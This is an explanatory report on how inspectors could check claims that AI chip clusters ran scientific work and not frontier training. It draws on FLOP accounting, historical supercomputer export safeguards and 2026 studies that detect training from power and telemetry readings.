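# Scientific Computing and Scientific AI Models as Explanations for the Use of AI Chips

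## Three kinds of scientific work that use AI chips

AI chips are processors that do many multiplications and additions at once. Companies use them to train language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and weather services, biologists and physicists use the same chips for scientific work. This overlap would matter if states agreed to limit frontier training, meaning the training of general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. An inspector might then see in a data centre's records that a cluster of 1,000 AI chips had run at full load for three weeks, and ask the operator, the organisation that runs the chips, what they were doing. The operator might answer that they were doing scientific work.

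This answer is a scientific-purpose claim. An operator would normally make it in a declaration, a formal statement to the inspecting body of what chips the operator has and what it used them for. No agreement with such declarations is in force, and the closest rules are domestic laws, lapsed regulations and proposals. The claim is vague because "science" could mean simulating a physical system, training a model on data from one field, or training a general-purpose model that scientists will use. An operator could honestly call any of these science, but only simulation would clearly comply with a limit on training.

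### Why the same chips and methods serve both

Google's TPU is essentially a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them suits a chip unusually well because doubling the sides of both grids increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data that the chip has to move only fourfold. Large multiplications therefore keep the arithmetic units busy instead of leaving them idle while data arrives from memory. Another chapter, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, gives this as a large part of the reason AI developers favour designs that consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

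*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an AI model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters to fit data. The computer runs a batch of data through the model to get a prediction, measures the error, works backwards through the model to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves them all a little. It then repeats this with the next batch.

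That procedure does not require text. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Its layers then alternate between attention, where each position draws on information from other positions, and blocks that transform the numbers at each position separately. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a developer can hide some letters and train a transformer to fill them in. For weather, the developer can cut a map of the atmosphere into patches, turn the temperature, wind and pressure in each patch into one token, and train the model to predict the map some hours later. The developer changes only how data becomes tokens and how the last layer's numbers become a prediction, and the layers in between do the same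 sort of arithmetic as a chatbot's.

### Simulation, domain models and general-purpose models

Simulation means solving the equations of a physical system numerically. A traditional weather simulation divides the atmosphere into cells, applies the laws of motion and heat to each cell, and calculates how the atmosphere changes a few minutes at a time. The run fits no parameters, and its output is a forecast. If the operator says that the three weeks went into simulation, the inspector has to find out whether the cluster trained anything.

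This question concerns the type of workload, and there is some reason to think an outsider can answer it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies that rent out computing power can learn about their customers' jobs from billing records and basic technical data on hardware use. It concludes that these companies can probably recognise large-scale training and measure how much computation it used. But it mainly contrasts training with inference, the running of a finished model, so telling training from simulation needs separate evidence.

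A domain model is a trained model whose data and outputs belong to one scientific field. Here the operator admits to training and says that the data were, for example, protein sequences or weather maps. The inspector then has to establish what data went into the model. According to Heim and colleagues, a computing provider cannot verify the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, considers tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that inspectors could add to existing hardware. These could measure how much energy a chip uses and how chips communicate, but they could not show what the chips compute.

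The same brief lists the provenance of training data among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. This probably isn't a contradiction, because the Board's options include audits by people, which need some access and trust. An auditor who can open the dataset can learn things that a meter outside the building can't measure. Inspectors could therefore check a domain-model claim in principle, but only if they, or some software that both sides trust, had access to the data.

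If a model is general-purpose, an inspector could confirm that everything in the declaration is true and still have found frontier training. For example, a laboratory might train a large model on scientific papers, textbooks, computer code and a good part of the web to help chemists plan experiments. The model would really be meant for that purpose, but it could also write software and do many other things unrelated to chemistry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones across many tasks. This definition does not depend on intended use, so under a rule that adopted it, the operator's purpose would be no defence, and the inspector would have to assess what the finished model can do.

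Science may also be a small part of such a project. Developers often train a general model first and then fine-tune it for a field. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation of the main training run. The largest share was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Developers have since put much more computation into the later stages of training, but a developer who truthfully reports tuning a model for chemistry could still have spent only a few hours out of three weeks of computing on that tuning.

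Real clusters also mix these jobs. A weather institute might simulate the atmosphere for ten days, then spend eleven days training a domain model on the results. A useful declaration would have to list each job separately, because a single label for all three weeks could hide a training run among simulations.

### Two ways to estimate training computation

The unit for measuring training is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. There are two common ways to estimate how many FLOP a training run used. One starts from the model:

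training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many, because it calculates how the error depends on the parameters (2 FLOP) and on each layer's inputs (another 2), which is needed to continue the calculation back to earlier layers. Tokens count each time the model trains on them, so ten passes over a small protein database take as much computation as one pass over a database ten times the size.

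The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It stays well below 100% even on a busy cluster, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for each other. Chips listed at "full load" in the inspector's records can therefore be running well below their peak speed. The two estimates should agree for the same run, and *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, sets them equal in one equation.

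The inspector's 1,000 chips might be Nvidia A100s, an older model with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 at peak speed does 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so 1,000 of them could do 5.7 × 10²³ in three weeks. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* assumes 40% utilisation, which would reduce the total to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the operator declares a transformer with 20 billion parameters and 1.9 trillion training tokens, training it would take 6 × 20 billion × 1.9 trillion FLOP, which is also about 2.3 × 10²³. The declared model is therefore the right size to account for the cluster's time, but neither calculation shows whether the tokens were amino acids or English.

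The inspector would learn more from a mismatch. If the operator declared a protein model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the first formula would give 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.3% of the hardware estimate. Utilisation is uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two, but for this model to account for all the chip time, the chips would have had to run at about 0.1% of their peak speed. The operator therefore either used the chips for other work or wasted the rest of the time.

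How To Scale Your Model illustrates the scale of large language models by applying both formulas to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 44 days on 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips at 40% utilisation.

The model-based formula holds for dense transformers, in which every token passes through every parameter once, and for sequences that are not too long. It fails in several situations that matter for science:

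- Simulation has no trained parameters and no tokens, so only the hardware estimate is left.
- Attention compares positions with each other, and the formula leaves that work out. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of the missing arithmetic to the counted arithmetic as T/8D, where T is the number of tokens in a sequence and D is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of about 8,000, the missing part catches up at around 64,000 tokens. Smaller models get there much sooner. A world map with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points, and a model of width 1,024 that treated each point as a token and compared all of them would do more than a hundred times the arithmetic that the formula counts. Designers avoid this by grouping points into patches or limiting which positions attend to each other, so the inspector needs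 to know the design before using the formula.
- Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel blocks and send each token through only a few of them, typically two. The right number to enter is the active parameters per token. If a model has eight such blocks and uses two, entering all of them overstates the work in those blocks fourfold.

A smaller discrepancy comes from saving memory. Developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, and the formula doesn't count this extra arithmetic. This alone can make an honest declaration somewhat lower than the hardware count.

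### Why a compute threshold cannot recognise science

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. European law sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an international agreement that would use such thresholds to limit training and would also track AI chips. The example cluster of A100s would need about two and a half years to reach the European threshold, though newer chips would take less time.

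Regulators like compute thresholds because computation is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and more of it tends to produce a more capable general-purpose model. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the amount of computation without seeing the architecture or the training data. For the same reason, this figure cannot distinguish a weather model from a chatbot, since a multiplication counts as one FLOP whether the numbers represent wind speeds or words.

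Computation is also a weaker indicator of danger for non-language models. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which computation tracks a model's prediction error, error tracks capabilities, and capabilities track risk, each imperfectly. The first link rests on scaling laws, which researchers have measured mostly in general-purpose models. There is little evidence that these laws hold for specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and data quality matters much more for such tools. They also need roughly a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a large number of laboratories, while one set for language models would miss them even if they were dangerous.

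Heim and Koessler want thresholds to work only as an initial filter, where crossing one leads to a closer look and what happens next depends on the result. Under a hard cap in an international agreement, crossing the threshold would itself be the violation. To spare science, the drafters would have to add a carve-out, a named exception that lets a class of work exceed a limit or skip a requirement. What operators may do would then depend partly on how they describe their work, so anyone planning a frontier training run would have a reason to call it science.

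### International talks in December 2026

The talks that governments have announced so far concern incidents, testing and military use. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A limit on training looks further off. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Even the executive who had proposed pacing frontier development conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might not be achievable (Hsiao, *The case for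 an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a paper on how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another party can check. For example, "the cluster ran this fluid-dynamics program and trained no model" might be concrete enough to check, while "the cluster did science" is too vague. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry.

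## Supercomputers exported for weather forecasting and other civilian research

American officials have judged claims of scientific purpose before. From the 1970s to the 1990s, foreign weather services and research institutes asked to buy supercomputers from American companies, saying they wanted them for civilian science. The same machines could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. An opinion piece in The Washington Post cited Energy Department estimates that designing the high-explosive part of a 1955-vintage nuclear weapon took about 180 physical tests, and that computation had since cut the number to fewer than five.

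The seller normally needed an export licence from the Commerce Department, which consulted the Defense Department and other agencies. Sales to Communist countries were also subject to COCOM, a committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls. Officials could refuse a sale or approve it with conditions on who used the machine and for what.

### Soviet weather forecasting and the safeguards of the 1970s

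The Soviet Union spent three years trying to buy a Cyber 76, a $13 million machine from the American company Control Data. According to Time, the stated purpose was a worldwide weather-forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations. Control Data promised that its own technicians would tend the machine and that a program would raise an alarm at the first attempt to change the machine's task. Defense Department scientists were still worried. The US government itself used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, decipher codes and analyse tracking reports on Russian submarines. President Carter at first favoured the sale but had second thoughts, and the Commerce Department refused the licence.

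So nobody found out whether the alarm would have worked. To work, it would have had to distinguish a weather program from other heavy numerical work on a machine its owners could reprogram.

Sellers could export less powerful computers on standard terms. National Security Decision Memorandum 247, preserved in the declassified CIA file *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), raised the limit for routine sales to Communist countries from a processing rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. COCOM would automatically approve a sale below that limit after 28 days if the buyer signed a statement of peaceful use and gave the seller's staff free access to the computer. The seller had to visit every month, or every quarter for weaker machines, to check that the computer had not moved and was still doing the approved work. Computers above the limit needed individual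 review.

Foreign policy could override these terms. In October 1976 the President approved the sale of a Control Data computer to China even though the deal did not meet the memorandum's safeguard requirements. The Secretary of State thought the sale served American interests, and the Secretary of Defense thought special conditions would keep the military benefit small.

The most detailed analysis of what such conditions could catch concerned a reservation system that IBM had proposed for Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. In October 1974, an export review board asked for a government task force to study safeguards against the buyer secretly using the system for other purposes. Ellsworth (1975), the assistant secretary of defense, sent the findings to the Secretary of Commerce in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*. The task force reasoned that diversion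 requires spare capacity and a way to use it unnoticed, and that this system had both. The main computer had to handle the busiest hours, so on average it had spare capacity. A second, backup computer could do other work with very little chance that an outside observer would notice.

The task force first looked for a hardware solution. Weapons calculations rely on floating-point arithmetic, which the booking system did not need, and IBM estimated that disabling it would cost about $50,000. But the machine loaded its floating-point instructions from a small disk that came with every computer in the series, so the Soviets could have restored the feature by obtaining a copy elsewhere and slightly changing the wiring. The task force also considered slowing the arithmetic down, but IBM estimated that the software changes would cost about $3 million. The task force concluded that no feasible change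 to the processors would work.

The remaining safeguards were on-site staff and regular reports. IBM staff would live on site for at least three years, and longer if the system was not yet spending 75% of its time on Intourist's work. Every month Intourist would send the US Embassy a report, countersigned by IBM, that divided each processor's time into categories such as scheduled work, maintenance, software development and idling. IBM's accounting software would produce the figures, and IBM could ask to see the documentation of any program that ran. If IBM staff were absent for more than 25% of a processor's running time, IBM had to report whether the machine had been idle or doing approved work. A processor that ran day and night could therefore run for about 180 hours a month without IBM staff present before the extra report was due.

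The task force thought that with these measures, a substantial diversion of the backup computer "would stand some chance of being detected". It saw no way to detect use by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB already received a daily list of arriving tourists, and it could get more information from the new system even if the system did only the licensed work. A usage log would not reveal this, because the KGB would be benefiting from the approved work itself. Ellsworth told the Commerce Department that he had serious doubts about approving the sale.

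*Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a similar plan for a truck foundry on the Kama River. The American seller was to keep staff on site for four or five years, but it would not let them collect figures on computer time for the US government, because the Soviets might accuse them of espionage. As a compromise, a representative of the foundry wrote the monthly reports and the seller countersigned them. GAO could not establish whether the final licence contained all the safeguards, because the Commerce Department could not find the licence.

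Officials had also hoped to limit the foundry's computer to the capacity its job required, but they could not do this precisely because the estimate depended on data supplied by the Soviets. An inspector who compares a declared model with a cluster's computing time, as in the earlier example, has the same problem if the operator supplies all the numbers.

Limits on computing power could also miss a component with military uses. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed the export to the Soviet Union of five seismic systems, which geologists use to look for oil. Reviewers compared the equipment's speed and capacity with the existing limits and analysed its software. According to GAO, nobody at any level recognised that the array processors in the systems could help to hunt submarines, although trade reports had made this widely known two years earlier.

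Many Western computers reached Soviet science. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) that scientific organisations had probably benefited most from these imports, particularly those working on nuclear physics. Nuclear physics is close enough to weapons work that an honest scientific purpose would not have ruled out military use, though the finding is not evidence of diversion. Russia's weather service eventually got its American supercomputers. The Moscow Times' *Weather With a Cray* reports that it bought two from Cray Research and expected a loan from the US Export-Import Bank to pay for them.

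### The Cray for India's monsoon forecasts

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the summer monsoon. In 1986, after a year of deadlock, American and Indian negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for one $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The two governments signed the sale agreement in October 1987, together with guidelines for later computer exports. An Indian spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* said the computer would be used for monsoon and other agricultural research.

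An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the United States would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger, more powerful X-MP/24. The minister said that the smaller model met India's needs and had identical processors. It could therefore still have run a forbidden calculation, but more slowly.

The stricter condition was on access. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that the machine was under direct US security at the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. There is some evidence that the guards enforced the restrictions. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) quotes Cray officials who pointed to Indian press complaints about "American highhandedness" after aeronautical engineers could not get access to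 the weather service's computer.

This evidence comes from a seller defending its sales, and it covers only people who asked openly. An access list cannot show whether an approved meteorologist is running a program for someone else. Detecting that would require someone to inspect the programs. The rule also kept the engineers out because of their field, though their work may have been as civilian as the forecasters'. Martin and Raghuram report that by 1996 a manager selling Cray's newer and much more advanced computers in India said the US government had relaxed its embargo.

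### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In October 1995 the United States loosened its controls and made the licensing threshold depend on the buyer. The rules measured a computer's maximum speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Sales to civilian buyers in Russia needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, but sales to military buyers or buyers involved in weapons proliferation needed one above 2,000. According to a GAO official's testimony to Congress (Johnson, 1997, *Export Controls*), the government could also demand limits on access, inspections of logs and output, on-site reviews of software, or remote electronic monitoring.

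That autumn two American manufacturers applied to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the laboratories that designed Russia's nuclear weapons. According to press reports cited by Johnson, the computers were for monitoring groundwater and air pollution. In the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, a spokesman for Convex, one of the applicants, said the company was ready to adopt a security plan against misuse. The Commerce Department blocked the exports by returning the applications without action, because it had too little information about how the computers would be used. The State Department later told the Russians that the sales were inconsistent with a policy against end uses or end users that directly or indirectly supported nuclear weapons. Under that policy, a better description of the pollution research would probably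 not have been enough to win approval.

In September 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sent Chelyabinsk-70 four computers worth $650,000 without a licence, according to the Arms Control Association. Silicon Graphics (1997) said in a statement that the buyer had given its purposes as modelling radioactive water pollution and the Earth's atmosphere and studying the safety of nuclear power plants. The company relied on a licence exception for machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, but the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* notes that the exception excluded nuclear and military sites.

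Silicon Graphics said it did not know Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site, but it could have checked a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, the guide listed the development of nuclear weapons as the laboratory's only product line.

IBM's Russian subsidiary sold computers to Arzamas-16 in late 1996 and early 1997. A State Department spokesman said the government believed it had turned down a licence request for these machines, according to the Acronym Institute's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase*. The subsidiary pleaded guilty and admitted it had reason to believe the computers would be used directly or indirectly for nuclear weapons work, according to the Acronym Institute. A judge fined it $8.5 million, the Commerce Department announced in *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million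 for Illegal Exports*. Silicon Graphics also paid fines.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation after Russia's minister of atomic energy talked about the purchases and suggested that the machines would simulate nuclear explosions, RFE/RL reported. The minister also indicated that computers would confirm the reliability of Russia's nuclear arsenal, according to Johnson. No inspector had uncovered any of this, and because the sellers had not obtained licences, there had been no occasion to negotiate access rules or logs.

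Such rules might not have worked well here anyway. A nuclear laboratory might plausibly model how radioactive material spreads through groundwater, and this may have been part of the plan. But a groundwater model and a warhead calculation are both simulations, so an inspector would have had to understand the programs to tell them apart.

Johnson also pointed out that buyers could connect the machines. If Chelyabinsk-70 had joined its new computers into one cluster, it would have had about 9,000 MTOPS, and other purchases the minister mentioned could have raised this to 14,000. GAO thought the laboratories had probably not owned anything above about 3,500 MTOPS before. Each computer could be below the 7,000 MTOPS limit of the exception that Silicon Graphics claimed, even if the cluster was well above that limit.

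### What a visit after delivery could establish

The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* explains that Congress responded to concerns about proliferation with new rules on licensing, advance notice and checks after delivery. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required these checks, called post-shipment verifications, for every high-performance computer sent to a "tier 3" country after 18 November 1997, with or without a licence. Tier 3 included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia.

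In fiscal year 1998, American companies exported 390 computers that required a check, and the Commerce Department completed 104 of the checks, or about 27%, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Almost two-thirds of the other 286 computers went to China, and the law set no deadline for the checks, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). China agreed to an arrangement for such checks only in June 1998. Johnson (2000) told Congress that the department did not visit computers shipped there before then and thought it would be futile to try.

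All 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence or exception. But another check, which the department had not finished, detected the possible diversion of two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore help to detect diversion, but all the completed checks could be favourable while a suspicious one was still open.

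GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* found that the checks were of reduced value because they verified where a computer was but not how it was used. Johnson made the same point in 2000 about the visits as officials traditionally conducted them. A visitor could not tell which programs a computer had run by looking at it. The 1995 policy had allowed for deeper inspections that would examine logs and software, but these required much more access.

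Some sites allowed no access. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that one American computer was bound for an Israeli site so secret that a Cray official likened it to "a black hole". An interagency group voted against the sale. The government then raised its definition of a supercomputer to 7,000 MTOPS, so the machine no longer needed a security plan. The sale could go ahead even though American staff still could not enter the site.

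GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, still had doubts in January 2004, when it published *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*. In 2008 it criticised a newer programme that let approved Chinese buyers receive certain goods without individual licences. The programme replaced mandatory checks with record reviews and optional site visits, but the Commerce Department had not reached an agreement with China on the visits, eWeek reported.

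### What carries over to AI chips

Under a limit on AI training, some claims of scientific use would be easier to check than these were. The Russian laboratories' stated and suspected uses were both simulation. An operator who claims to have run only simulations would be denying that it trained AI models, and an inspector may be able to tell training from simulation without understanding the physics. A claim to have trained a domain model is closer to the Russian case, because the permitted and forbidden work are both training. If a general-purpose model really is for science, the inspector has the same problem the task force had with the KGB, because the approved use and the worrying use are the same.

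Intourist's monthly report was in effect a declaration. Accounting for time in this way should work better against frontier training than against weapons work, because a weapons calculation might fit into a few unattended nights, while frontier training occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But the allowance for unexplained time would have to be much tighter, because a quarter of a 40,000-chip cluster is 10,000 chips, more than the 8,960 in the earlier estimate for training Llama 3. The task force also noted, in discussing Intourist, that a small share of a system can do more when the system is larger.

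Inspection also becomes harder as the number of sites grows. The task force warned that because safeguards only lower the likelihood of diversion at each site, every additional site raises the chance that a significant diversion somewhere goes undetected. If each site had an independent 1% chance of this, the chance of at least one would be about 10% for ten sites and 63% for a hundred. The Commerce Department could not keep up with 390 computers in a year. AI chips are far more numerous, but large training runs need them close together, so for frontier training inspectors could visit data centres instead of tracing every chip.

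However, chips can be moved out of those buildings. The task force had a similar worry about Intourist's disk drives, which were easy to remove and attach to another computer. It recommended frequent inventories and, preferably, supplying only as many drives as the system needed. A visitor checking on AI chips would have to count them as well as confirm that the cluster exists. A threshold for each machine would be even less useful than it was for Chelyabinsk-70, because companies buy AI chips to connect them to each other.

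Visits were best at establishing where a computer was, which is less useful when people can use it remotely. American officials were already discussing uncontrolled access to supercomputers in August 1985. That month, the State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) recorded that an international regime barred nationals of COCOM's proscribed countries from using the machines.

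The argument grew sharper over the proposed sale of a Cray supercomputer for a networked university system in Israel. The manufacturer believed that weapons designers would not risk exposing their data and software on an open network. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, an official who opposed the sale answered that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". The Energy Department came to accept the sale of the Cray but opposed some smaller machines for in-house use, because scientists using those machines to work on a bomb would be harder to detect.

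Both sides had a point, and cloud computing raises the same dispute on a larger scale. A guard at the door, as in New Delhi, would not restrict a customer who logs in from another country, and the cloud company's billing records would not show what data that customer used. To check, an inspector would need something like modern training records or would have to re-run part of the declared computation.

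The biggest difference may be that American officials could refuse a sale when they had doubts. They refused the Cyber 76 and returned the applications for the Russian laboratories, leaving the buyers to find another supplier or go without. Under an international agreement, many operators would already have their chips, and each country would be inspecting the other. An inspector who could not tell whether a cluster had been used for science would have no sale to block, so the agreement would have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

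## Telling simulation from AI training by power draw, telemetry and number format

Scientific computing sometimes runs on AI chips, but Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that it can likely be distinguished from AI work by observable properties. These include how much power the chips draw, how steadily they work, how much data the servers exchange and which number formats the calculations use.

Little of the evidence at the time compared simulation with AI training. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues collected recordings of 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster. They built classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to identify which of 26 types of neural network a chip was training. Each classifier used 60 seconds of seven readings from the chip, such as its temperature and power draw. The best one was right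 93% of the time on recordings from the middle of a job. It did worse on the first minute, probably because loading data looks much the same for every network. Every job in the collection was AI training, so the result could not show what a simulation's readings look like.

Heim and colleagues also doubted that results of this kind would carry over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers who produced them had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator. Three studies published in 2026 come closer to the inspector's problem because they recorded both AI and non-AI work and tested attempts to hide training from the detector.

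### Why training is recognisable

Inference needs only the forward pass, while training adds the backward pass and the parameter update. Because the backward pass takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much arithmetic and energy as inference. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer time or reduce it by training less, but cannot train without it.

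This helps tell training from inference, but it is little help in identifying simulation. A simulation has no forward pass to serve as a baseline, and it can keep a chip as busy as training does.

The parameter update is more distinctive. For each parameter, the chip fetches a few numbers from memory, does a handful of operations on them and writes the results back. Its arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for memory, so the chip draws less current than during the large matrix multiplications of the forward and backward passes. This causes a short dip in current at every step. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update did more than anything else to make training stand out. For three of the larger models in their study, updates were 1.06 to 1.24 seconds apart when the chip processed several small batches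 before each one.

In a large training run, the chips have to combine their results before they update the parameters, so their power draw rises and falls together. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in simulated power readings for a whole data centre. With at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

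The permitted work in that test was inference, and simulation might be harder to tell from training. Like training, a weather simulation repeats the same calculations at every step, and its chips wait for each other because each one needs the latest values from neighbouring regions of the atmosphere. A detector that looked only for regular dips might mistake this for training, so it would need more detail, such as the shape of each dip.

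### Built-in readings and an external probe

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the readings that Nvidia's chips already produce about their own operation. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data flow in and out of the chip. None of the readings contains the program, the data or the model's parameters, so an operator could share them without revealing trade secrets.

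The study covered 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. The other work included 65 runs of scientific computing, such as fast Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and n-body simulations, which follow many objects that attract or repel each other. The rest were mostly cryptocurrency mining, video work and idle chips.

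Their classifier used half-minute windows of readings to determine whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection, missing 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. The version they propose for actual use has two stages. The first determines whether the work is AI at all, relying heavily on levels such as memory use and power draw, and should exclude simulations. If the work is AI, the second uses the rhythm and shape of the readings to determine whether it is training.

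For a scientific operator, false alarms matter most. A chip produces about 60,000 half-minute windows in three weeks, and a 3.1% false-alarm rate would flag nearly 1,900 of them. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and act only on long runs. This would filter out random errors, but the errors may not be random. A scientific program that resembles training for half a minute will probably still resemble it an hour later, so the classifier would repeatedly flag an honest operator.

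The classifier is most likely to make this mistake on unfamiliar programs. When Rahman and Tajdari left one undisguised type of work out of the examples it learned from and then tested it on that type, its accuracy averaged 97.6%. That is still high, but accuracy may be lower for some types of work, and a physics institute may run code unlike anything in the collection. The experiments also used at most eight Nvidia chips in a single server, so error rates may differ for a cluster of 1,000 chips or for chips made by Google or AMD.

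An operator who controls the software could also falsify the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware will prevent this.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second, rather than using the chip's own readings. The inspector would own the probe, so the operator could not rewrite its output. But someone would have to install it and guard it against tampering, which probably means a continuing presence on site.

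They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models excluded from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing training. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a practical instrument could sample much more slowly.

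The non-AI workloads were mostly single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers, copying memory, fast Fourier transforms and multiplying sparse matrices (those with mostly zeros). Some of these are important parts of physics programs, but a full weather simulation combines many such operations, reads and writes large files and exchanges data between chips. The results make it likely that an inspector could tell simulation from training, but they come from pieces of simulations and small examples. A trial on the programs that weather services and materials laboratories run would be much better evidence.

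### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier that looks for training has to learn from examples of training, which may come from different chips and programs than the operator's. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. The inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does this work. A model learns from these reference recordings alone, then scores how unusual each later five-second window looks. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of recordings of declared work would exceed it. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

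Kimpson tried this on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The detection model flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, though it had been given no examples of training. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

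An alarm from this system means only that the work is undeclared. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the scores for this work overlapped with those for training. An institute that declared one physics program but ran another could therefore trigger an alarm without training anything. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not itself establish a violation.

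The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings, one set for the model to learn from and another to fix the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would have noticed. When idling was missing only from the first set, its unusual scores in the second pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on the declared work, so nothing warned of the mistake.

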